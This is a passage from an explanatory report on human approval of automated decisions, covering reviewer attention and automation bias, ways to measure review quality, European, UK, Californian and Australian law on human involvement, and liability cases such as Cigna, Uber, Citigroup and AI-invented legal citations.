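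Attention may matter as much as expectation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If that is right, breaks may help approvers more than warnings do.

These experiments used pictures, and reading a contract or a code change is a different task, so the exact miss rates don't carry over. But it would be surprising if people who read hundreds of sound documents were immune to the same effect.

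The obvious remedies have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and using eye tracking to show them which areas they hadn't looked at. Neither removed the low-prevalence effect. This is discouraging for organisations that want to fix hasty approvals with a minimum review time.

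### Deferring to a machine

When a machine prepares the decision, approvers have a suggested answer in front of them as well as low expectations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. The finding about effort is firmer, because attitudes can't be assigned at random, and it is easier to act on. If "Accept" takes one click and "Reject" opens a form with six boxes, the designer has made it harder to reject a suggestion than to approve it.

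An AI that is right most of the time is especially hard to oversee. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judged the output of such a system, and finds that it was hard to give them useful help. A reviewer who has just seen the AI give nine good answers has reason to trust the tenth, and that trust is usually justified.

Studies don't always find automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that did and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from an online marketplace for small tasks, who had no stake in the answer and an incentive to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Thirteen studies are only a rough guide, but they suggest that laboratory results may exaggerate how much specialists defer to automated systems.

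Specialists can still be misled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. It also cites a study of Kentucky judges who at first adjusted their decisions to the recommendations of a risk-prediction tool, then drifted back. The judges' case shows that people may come to ignore a machine's advice rather than follow it.

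The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people's early experience of a system strongly affects how they use it later, and suggests helping them form accurate expectations. One way could be to show new approvers some of the machine's real mistakes in their first week.

### Better ways to measure a gate

#### Planted faults

The most direct test is to submit an item with a known fault and see whether the approver refuses it. Many countries require this at airports, where a system called Threat Image Projection adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take extra training.

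Planting faults also makes the measured catch rate more precise. If 20 items in 1,000 are faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain about two faults, and missing one changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak gives this example for AI systems that grade work, and it applies equally to people. With 40 planted faults, one miss changes the rate by only 2.5 points, which is precise enough to distinguish a careful approver from an idle one.

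Planted faults can improve attention as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among L shapes, with a T present in 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that were rich in Ts and told the students the answers afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the other displays. The effect was large (partial eta squared 0.25), and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But in a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Eye tracking suggested that people had learned what to look for rather than to search more of the display. If a company plants only missing permission checks, its reviewers may therefore get better only at finding that kind of fault.

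Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that Wolfe's earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection compared with having two people screen. Planted faults are therefore more dependable for measuring detection than for improving it.

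Tests that use planted faults are also easy to undermine. Colleagues can warn each other that a test is under way, and approvers may learn to recognise the made-up supplier names. A manager who wants a good score can plant only obvious faults. The software must also remove each planted fault after the decision, or the company could pay a fake invoice.

#### Review time against length

Comparing review time with document length, as the Utah researchers did, takes little work because the data are often already in the log. The comparison can show that an approver did not read an item in full, but it cannot prove that the approver did, because someone who knows about the measure can open the document and wait ten minutes before approving it. De Figueiredo and colleagues oppose a compulsory timer for this reason, since officers would wait longer while judges might read no more than before.

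Review times may do more good if approvers see their own. The Utah judges were shocked to hear that any review took less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all the judges overestimate how long they spend. Approvers who see their times privately also have less reason to fake them.

#### Edits

An approver who narrows the scope of a search or asks for a missing test has responded to the evidence, even if the item is eventually approved. Edits can therefore show that approvers are doing useful work even when they refuse almost nothing. In Utah, a lack of edits suggested weak review. The researchers found numerous warrants with missing addresses or confusing language, most often because the judge seemed to have kept the officer's exact wording.

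A count of edits is the easiest measure to inflate, because reviewers can make trivial changes such as moving a comma. An organisation should count only the edits that change what will happen. A lack of edits is also ambiguous, since good work may not need any.

#### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a second approver assesses a random sample of past items without knowing the first approver's decisions. This can reveal real faults of kinds that nobody thought to plant, and it gives a rough catch rate. For example, judges might refuse 70 of 1,000 warrant applications, all correctly. If a re-review finds that 2% of the 930 approved applications were faulty, the judges caught 70 of about 89 faults, or 79%. If it finds that 10% were faulty, they caught 70 of 163, or 43%.

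The sample needs to include refused items, because a second reviewer who sees only approved ones already knows what the first reviewer decided. Many organisations would have to change which records they keep. Utah's public safety department told the researchers that it deletes applications 21 days after submission. The researchers could get the text of approved applications only because the courts keep those separately.

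Two reviewers with the same training may miss the same fault. When the standard is as vague as probable cause, a disagreement between them doesn't prove that either was wrong. Colleagues who take turns reviewing each other's work also have a reason to be lenient. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that judges go over past decisions with prosecutors, police and defence lawyers, which would make it harder for judges to agree with each other unchallenged.

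#### Finding the cause

A low catch rate shows that approval has become a formality for some faults, but not why. To find out, an organisation can change one condition at a time and plant the same kinds of fault before and after each change. It could halve the number of items that some randomly chosen approvers review, and ask others to record their own answer before they see the machine's. If the first group catches more faults, the approvers were short of time. If only the second group does, they were probably deferring to the machine, and hiring more approvers would not have helped.

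## What the law counts as human involvement

Under some laws, the presence of a human reviewer can change which rules apply, even if that reviewer approves everything unread. Lawmakers bring people into automated decisions in three ways. They can require a human to make the decision, as California does when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. They can regulate only decisions made without human involvement, as European data-protection law does. Or they can let software decide and give the person affected a right to human review afterwards. Many laws combine these approaches.

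### The incentive to add a reviewer

Regulating only unreviewed decisions gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything without checking it. Suppose a lender uses software to decide 100,000 loan applications a year. If it admits that the decisions are automated, it must tell applicants and reconsider a refusal when someone objects. If 2,000 people object and each case takes half an hour, this takes 1,000 hours of staff time. The lender could instead pay someone to click "Confirm" on all 100,000 decisions at five seconds each, which takes about 139 hours. If the law accepts the click as human involvement, the lender saves about 861 hours, and the 2,000 applicants who would have objected lose their right to have their refusals reconsidered.

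Properly reviewing every application, at six minutes each, would take 10,000 hours. If the law does not count a reviewer's click as human involvement, the cheapest lawful option is to automate openly and handle applicants' objections. Applicants may be better off with that than with an inattentive reviewer.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how hard it is to police this kind of boundary. The law requires employers to publish bias audits of hiring software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits. Many of the others may not use such software. But each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

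### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*). An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least offer human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

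European regulators' guidelines say human intervention has to be "meaningful" rather than a token gesture, as quoted in LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's public-sector technology office. The guidelines reject a literal reading of "solely", which would exempt any decision that a clerk had played any part in.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap, in a case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

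The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the bank's decision and the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects.

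Having a loan officer at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score almost always led to refusal. But frequent agreement between the officer and the score is ambiguous evidence, as is a high approval rate.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, proposed a better test in 2019. According to Data Protection Report (2019), it warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

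#### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 is still in force as the EU adopted it in 2016, but EU institutions are negotiating changes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Under the current text, a lender that employs loan officers might struggle to show that it needs software to decide.

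EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The first compromise draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change, and EDRi welcomed that in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) partly reinstated the change. That draft restores the wording of a right, but its explanatory text still allows a company to automate a decision that a human could take.

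The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, and that negotiations cannot start until it does. Both the Commission's proposal and the May draft keep the phrase "based solely on automated processing". They would make it easier to take decisions without a human, without changing how much a human has to do to count as involved.

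### The UK's test

The UK has already replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

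Organisations in the UK may now automate most significant decisions. They must inform the people affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. An organisation therefore gains less from adding a nominal reviewer to an ordinary decision than it would under the EU prohibition. With health data, the reviewer could still make an otherwise forbidden decision lawful.

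With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations specifying which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to rule out quick confirmations or to declare them sufficient.

#### The ICO's draft guidance

The ICO published draft guidance on the new test on 31 March 2026. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the reviewer should:

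- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, since the designer's work ends before the software decides anything about a particular person. But if a business chooses which types of payment card to accept and software enforces that choice, the ICO considers the decision to have been made by a human. The software applies a rule without assessing the customer.

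In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. In its example of a solely automated decision, a bank's software raises customers' credit limits, and a human reviews the result only if someone challenges it.

Most of the ICO's five criteria concern the reviewer's position, which an organisation can easily document with a training certificate and a job description that grants authority to overrule the software. The Utah judge who approved a long warrant application in 46 seconds had the training, the authority and the evidence. Only the last criterion clearly depends on whether the reviewer used the evidence, so a regulator should ask for proof of it first.

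The guidance was still a draft in August 2026. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, with a statutory code to follow. The ICO spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to a law firm's article on Chambers, a legal directory. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is.

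The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) also lets police forces withhold the usual safeguards when telling a suspect about an automated decision could ruin an investigation. A force that does so must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review happens without a complaint, which makes sense because suspects cannot contest a decision they don't know about.

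### California's three-part definition

California also regulates decisions made without a human, but puts its test for human involvement in the definition of the technology. Its rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. The state's privacy agency finalised the rules in September 2025, and businesses already using such software for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

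Software falls outside the definition if a human is involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Someone who looks only at a score, without opening the application form that came with it, probably fails the second requirement.

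The definition matters more because the agency narrowed the rules before adopting them. Under the final version, hiring a reviewer can be enough to avoid the rules. It would not have been enough under an earlier draft, which also covered software that substantially *facilitated* a human decision.

California also allows for human review after the decision. A business must generally let people opt out of automated decisions, but it doesn't have to if it lets them appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the result.

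Suppose an employer uses software to score job applications. The British and Californian tests would probably treat four arrangements like this:

| What the recruiter does | UK, under the ICO draft | California |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each application and score, and can change the result | Human involvement | Human involvement |
| Confirms each score without opening the application | None | None |
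| Reads one application in 20 | Only for the one | Only for the one |
| Reads an application if the rejected person appeals | None, but it can serve as a required safeguard | None, but it can replace the opt-out |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

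Most of Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do. An employer might provide a clear display, a course on automation bias and a working override button, and still have overseers who never disagree with the software. A regulator could object, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but the article does not generally require a human to approve each decision.

Remote biometric identification is the exception. If a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a name on a watchlist, the law requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, and those are some of the technology's most likely uses.

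Article 14 requires the two people to verify the match "separately", but it doesn't bar them from knowing each other's answers. The Act's preamble suggests that having the system log both verifications automatically could be enough. Even if the two never speak, both start from the software's proposed match, which primes them to agree with it. A police force could make the checks more independent by showing each person the camera image with several similar faces, only one of which is the software's choice.

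Organisations can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules by limiting software to preparatory work for a human assessment, unless the software profiles people. This creates some of the same incentive as Article 22, because the software's classification can depend on how much the human supposedly does.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an EU amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This amendment is separate from the unfinished changes to the GDPR.

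### Uber's fraud reviews

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's claim that humans had reviewed its decisions to deactivate four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The deactivations cut off the drivers' income from the app. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the drivers received deactivation notices without any personal contact or chance to respond. They asked Uber for their data and an explanation of how it had reached its decisions. The GDPR lets people demand meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision, so the case depended partly on whether a human had taken part.

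Uber said that a risk team in Kraków manually investigated each case that its software flagged as possible fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". It found no example of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and then deciding the case on the basis of that conversation.

According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court held that Uber had wrongly refused three drivers' information requests, but did not find enough to conclude the same about the fourth. Eurofound reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

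Uber lost because it could not show what its staff in Kraków had done, so the judgment does not prove that nobody there read the files. A company with careful reviewers could lose in the same way if it kept poor records. Notes of a conversation with a driver would have helped Uber, as would examples of drivers the software had flagged and the team had cleared. Such evidence is similar to the edits and refusals that an organisation can use to measure its own approval gates.

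The judgment gave the drivers access to information but did not restore their accounts. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) discusses it alongside two others from the same day about Uber and its rival Ola, and treats them as important for the right to an explanation. An explanation can help a driver challenge a deactivation, but the driver may still lose.

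### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so patients who object to a cursory review have to rely on some other duty. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, the patients relied on a duty in their own health plans.

The case concerns PxDx, a system that compares the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the insurer Cigna will pay. If the codes don't match, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor to deny. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. At the median speed of the Utah judges, who took just under three minutes per warrant, the same claims would have taken about 14,000 hours.

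The patients sued in July 2023 and alleged that Cigna had let software do the work of doctors. Cigna denies wrongdoing and describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that involves no AI and speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures. It also says that it uses PxDx after treatment, so a denial doesn't prevent care. The patient may still get an unexpected bill.

In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case but let a narrower version continue. One surviving claim, under the federal employee benefits law ERISA, was that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans in their members' interests. The plan terms were central because they gave decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. The judge accepted that the patients could plausibly argue Cigna had violated those terms by letting an algorithm decide.

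Cigna's approval gate therefore became binding in much the same way as the online shop's promise to its large customer. The patients would have had a weaker case if the plans had promised only "a review process", even with the doctors working just as fast.

The case may also depend on what it means for a doctor to make a decision. Cigna could argue that the medical judgement lies in choosing which diagnoses justify a test, and that little is then left to decide about each claim. The patients can reply that a list of codes omits the facts that make someone an exception, and that the plan promised a decision by a doctor.

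No court has yet settled this. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to request to represent a wider class of patients, with the last brief due in March 2027. Their filing, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), gives a trial date of 30 November 2027. A similar case about PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut.

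### Insurance laws that require a clinician

Several states have since made the clinician's role a legal requirement. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI but forbids the software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and circumstances. A 1.2-second review is very unlikely to meet that requirement.

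The restriction applies to refusals, so an insurer can still let software approve routine treatment immediately. This is sensible because a wrongful refusal mostly harms the patient, while a wrongful approval mainly costs the insurer money. Limiting the restriction to refusals also leaves doctors fewer cases to read. If software approves 90,000 of 100,000 requests, reviewing the other 10,000 for ten minutes each takes doctors about 1,667 hours, a tenth of the time they would need to review every request.

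Other states have passed similar laws. Texas prohibits automated systems from making adverse decisions about the necessity of care, and Maryland bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care. Arizona requires a medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Arizona's wording is the most useful of the three against rubber-stamping because it directly addresses reviewers' deference to recommendations.

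Because these laws require a human reviewer, insurers have no incentive to hire one as a way to avoid the rules. An insurer can still save money by making the review superficial, and none of these laws sets a minimum review time. A minimum might not help, as the Utah researchers argued about judges. ERISA generally overrides state insurance laws for health plans that employers fund themselves, so many American workers still depend on their plan's wording.

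### Does a decision need a mind?

In Europe, people usually have more protection when a decision involves no human thought, but in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the lack of human thought left an Australian taxpayer with less protection.

Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. An official at the tax office entered details into a computer system, which generated a letter from a template. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich paid it. The tax office later demanded more interest and said that it had sent the letter by mistake and that nobody had decided to waive the rest.

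Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but the official had not considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology, since machines now do some or all of the deciding without human thought.

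The dissent is more persuasive on fairness. Someone who receives an official letter can't know what its sender was thinking. Under the majority's rule, an agency can automate its letters and later disown one because nobody thought about it. The rule protects public money when software sends an absurd offer, but a court could deal with obvious mistakes without requiring a mental process in every case.

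Some Australian statutes specifically treat a computer's output as an official's decision. Pintarich's case did not involve one of them, so the judgment doesn't make all automated government decisions in Australia invalid. The mental-process test matters where Parliament has not passed such a provision.

The case also shows why a law needs to specify what happens when human involvement is missing. An automated refusal might remain valid but trigger a right of review, be unlawful, or not legally exist. The last result could help someone refused a benefit, because the original application would still await a decision, but it can cost money for someone who received a promise, as Pintarich did.

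### Green's critique and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing and correcting an algorithm's errors. He also argued that the policies give governments and software vendors a reason to use faulty algorithms and a front-line worker to blame when the algorithms fail.

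Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. As evidence, a benefits office might plant known errors among the software's recommendations and publish the share that caseworkers catch. Neither the ICO's draft criteria nor California's definition requires anything like this.

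Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that people do more in automated systems than correct errors. A human may give reasons, treat the applicant with respect, take responsibility or slow the process down. A caseworker who misses most of an algorithm's mistakes might still be valuable to a claimant who wants to explain an unusual situation to someone. This limits Green's argument, but it doesn't support a policy whose stated purpose is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which job the human has and design the system around it.

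Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes treating them as democracies treat officials, with duties to give reasons, limited mandates, collective decisions and outside scrutiny. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job, and the right intentions. On this view, oversight may fail because an organisation did not provide those conditions, rather than because oversight cannot work.

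Whether Green is right therefore depends partly on how much a reviewer's catch rate improves under better conditions. The evidence on reviewers' attention gives some hope, since planted faults helped people find rare targets, but many other remedies failed. But Green's proposal leaves room for effective oversight. It only requires an agency to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it, and an agency that has met the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues should be able to do so.

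His alternative, democratic approval of an algorithm, has a weakness because it is also an approval gate. A council committee with forty items on its agenda may give a technical report no more attention than a judge gives a warrant application.

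## Who answers when an approved decision is wrong

Suppose a hospital's software miscalculates a chemotherapy dose, a pharmacist approves it, and the patient is badly harmed. The pharmacist has to explain the approval to investigators, and the hospital compensates the patient. A regulator fines the executive who introduced the software without testing it, while the local newspaper blames the pharmacist. The supplier may lose nothing, because its contract with the hospital limits what it owes.

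When an approved decision is wrong, different parties may have to explain it, pay compensation, be punished and take the blame. Naming an "Accountable person" on a form usually settles only who explains. Courts decide who pays compensation, and often look first at who employed whom. Regulators and courts impose penalties. Colleagues, newspapers and the public can blame someone without evidence, and that blame can end a career without any legal penalty.

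### The employer usually pays

In England and the United States, an employer is normally liable for harm that an employee carelessly causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong (vicarious liability). The patient can therefore sue the hospital for the pharmacist's carelessness without showing that any manager made a mistake. The pharmacist is liable too, but the hospital has more money and better insurance. The rule also gives the hospital a reason to organise the work safely.

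An extra approver does little to change who compensates the patient. The hospital owes the same amount whether one pharmacist or three approved the dose. The patients in the Cigna case likewise sued the insurer, not the doctors who signed the denials.

Vicarious liability has two limits. It generally doesn't cover independent contractors, so a patient whose scan was read by an outside radiology practice may have to sue the practice instead of the hospital. It also requires an employee to have been at fault. If the hospital's pharmacist did everything a careful pharmacist would do, the patient needs another basis for a claim, such as showing that the hospital was careless in choosing the software.

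An injured person can also sue the supplier. A new EU directive treats software as a product, so the person can claim compensation from the maker of defective software without proving that the maker was careless. They still have to show that the software was defective, and the directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Clinicians disagree about how much responsibility suppliers should bear. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

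### Citigroup's 711 warnings

An employer can also be punished for how it designed a gate. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for the value in dollars. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the next quarter of an hour.

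The trader checked the size of the order in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. The warning meant to show the order's total value showed only a message that the software couldn't find it. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings", then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed a total of about $196 billion. The list of warnings had appeared at 08:56, and orders began to reach the trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader would have had to read about 18 warnings a second to get through them all.

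These boxes were reminders rather than approval gates, because the trader could dismiss them without anyone else's approval. Citigroup also had "hard blocks", limits a trader could not override. These were gates with software as the approver, and they stopped $248 billion of the order. Later controls suspended most of the rest, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the order at 09:10. An index of European shares fell just over 4% in the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

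Another hard block, on the total value of an order, would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and its London desk got one 11 days after the incident.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined it another £33,880,000. Both figures include a 30% discount for settling. The FCA's reasons included the missing block and a pop-up that traders could override without reading. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the regulator had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls.

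Neither notice penalised the trader. The regulators treated a typing mistake as something a bank should expect and the missing gate as the bank's failure. This seems right, although the trader could have stopped the sale just by reading the figure in the last box, which was more than 3,000 times too large.

Colleagues also missed chances to help. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the team covering didn't escalate 284 alerts. A third team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

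### The executive who owns the process

When a bank is fined, its shareholders bear the cost and the people who designed the process may lose nothing, which weakens the fine as a deterrent. The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, tries to fix this by requiring banks to give named executives written responsibility for the main parts of their business. Each executive must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part follows the rules, and is liable for a failure only if the regulator shows that those steps were inadequate.

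The PRA used this power against Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. Online, telephone and branch banking had serious failures, and some problems lasted for months. SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the platform with help from its own suppliers.

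The approval to go ahead rested on a chain of assurances. SABIS's suppliers confirmed to it that they were ready, or promised to confirm this. SABIS then wrote to TSB that it was confident in the platform, although some tests were unfinished. In a memo recommending the move, Abarca assured TSB that SABIS was ready and that TSB could rely on SABIS's letter.

According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), parts of SABIS's letter expressed expectations rather than facts, and some suppliers had attached caveats to their statements. Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had examined those statements critically. The board's papers did not include the letter, so directors saw only his assurance about it. Like a double check in which the second person copies the first, such a chain produces several approvals that may all depend on one person's optimism.

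The PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that TSB paid a £48.65 million fine and £32.7 million in redress to customers. The PRA's findings concerned how TSB and Abarca had supervised SABIS, since a bank remains responsible for work it gives to a supplier, even one in the same group.

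Written responsibilities mattered in this case because TSB had split its outsourcing duties between two senior managers and given Abarca the relationship with SABIS. He was also punished for his own assurance rather than for a subordinate's mistake. The law firm Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* noted that this left open whether senior managers might answer for misconduct by the people below them.

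#### What a US executive certifies

When a company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify a financial report under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, they state that, as far as they know, it contains no materially untrue statement. A separate section makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it doesn't meet the legal requirements. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the officer certified it wilfully.

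Those penalties are far heavier than Abarca's fine but harder to impose, because prosecutors must prove what the officer knew. An executive who carelessly trusted a supplier's letter would probably not have committed this crime. The British regulator only had to prove that a reasonable chief information officer would have done more.

Another section of the US act can require the chief executive and chief financial officer to repay a year's bonuses if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, even if neither of them was at fault. This gives executives a reason to look for problems they might otherwise prefer not to know about.

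### When the signer is personally responsible

In some professions, people take on personal duties each time they sign a document. A lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries and that their claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. This rule has come up when lawyers filed documents citing court cases that AI tools had invented.

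In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, decided in Wyoming in February 2025, three lawyers' signatures appeared on a filing that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One of the lawyers had got the cases from his firm's AI tool. The judge removed him from the case and fined him $3,000, and fined the other two, who had not checked the citations, $1,000 each. The rule they breached allows lawyers to use such a tool but requires them to check a filing before signing it.

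In *Johnson v. Dunn*, in July 2025, a judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers enough, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers over invented citations and disqualified them from the case. She did not sanction their firm, which she found had acted reasonably. In the Citigroup case, by contrast, regulators punished the employer but not the individual.

The difference is fair because the lawyers had much more control than the Citigroup trader. Anyone with access to a legal database can check within minutes whether a case exists, and a lawyer can delete a false citation before filing. The trader had to find one important fact among hundreds of warnings in a system someone else had designed.

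EU law requires a medicine manufacturer to have a Qualified Person, usually a scientist with a relevant degree and practical experience, who certifies each batch before sale. A factory is harder to check than a list of citations, because this person can't test every tablet or watch every machine. EU guidance therefore lets them rely on colleagues and on the factory's quality system, as long as they have continuing assurance that this reliance is justified. Abarca failed a similar test when he relied on SABIS's letter.

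The company that holds the licence for a medicine remains ultimately responsible for its safety, quality and effectiveness, while the Qualified Person answers for whether each batch was made and checked according to the rules. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting these duties. The law also protects the Qualified Person's power to refuse a batch, because a sales director who wants it released can't certify it instead.

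### How mock jurors judge someone who overrules AI

In US malpractice trials, jurors may have to decide whether a professional was careless, which is often unclear. An AI system's opinion can affect how they judge a professional who disagreed with it.

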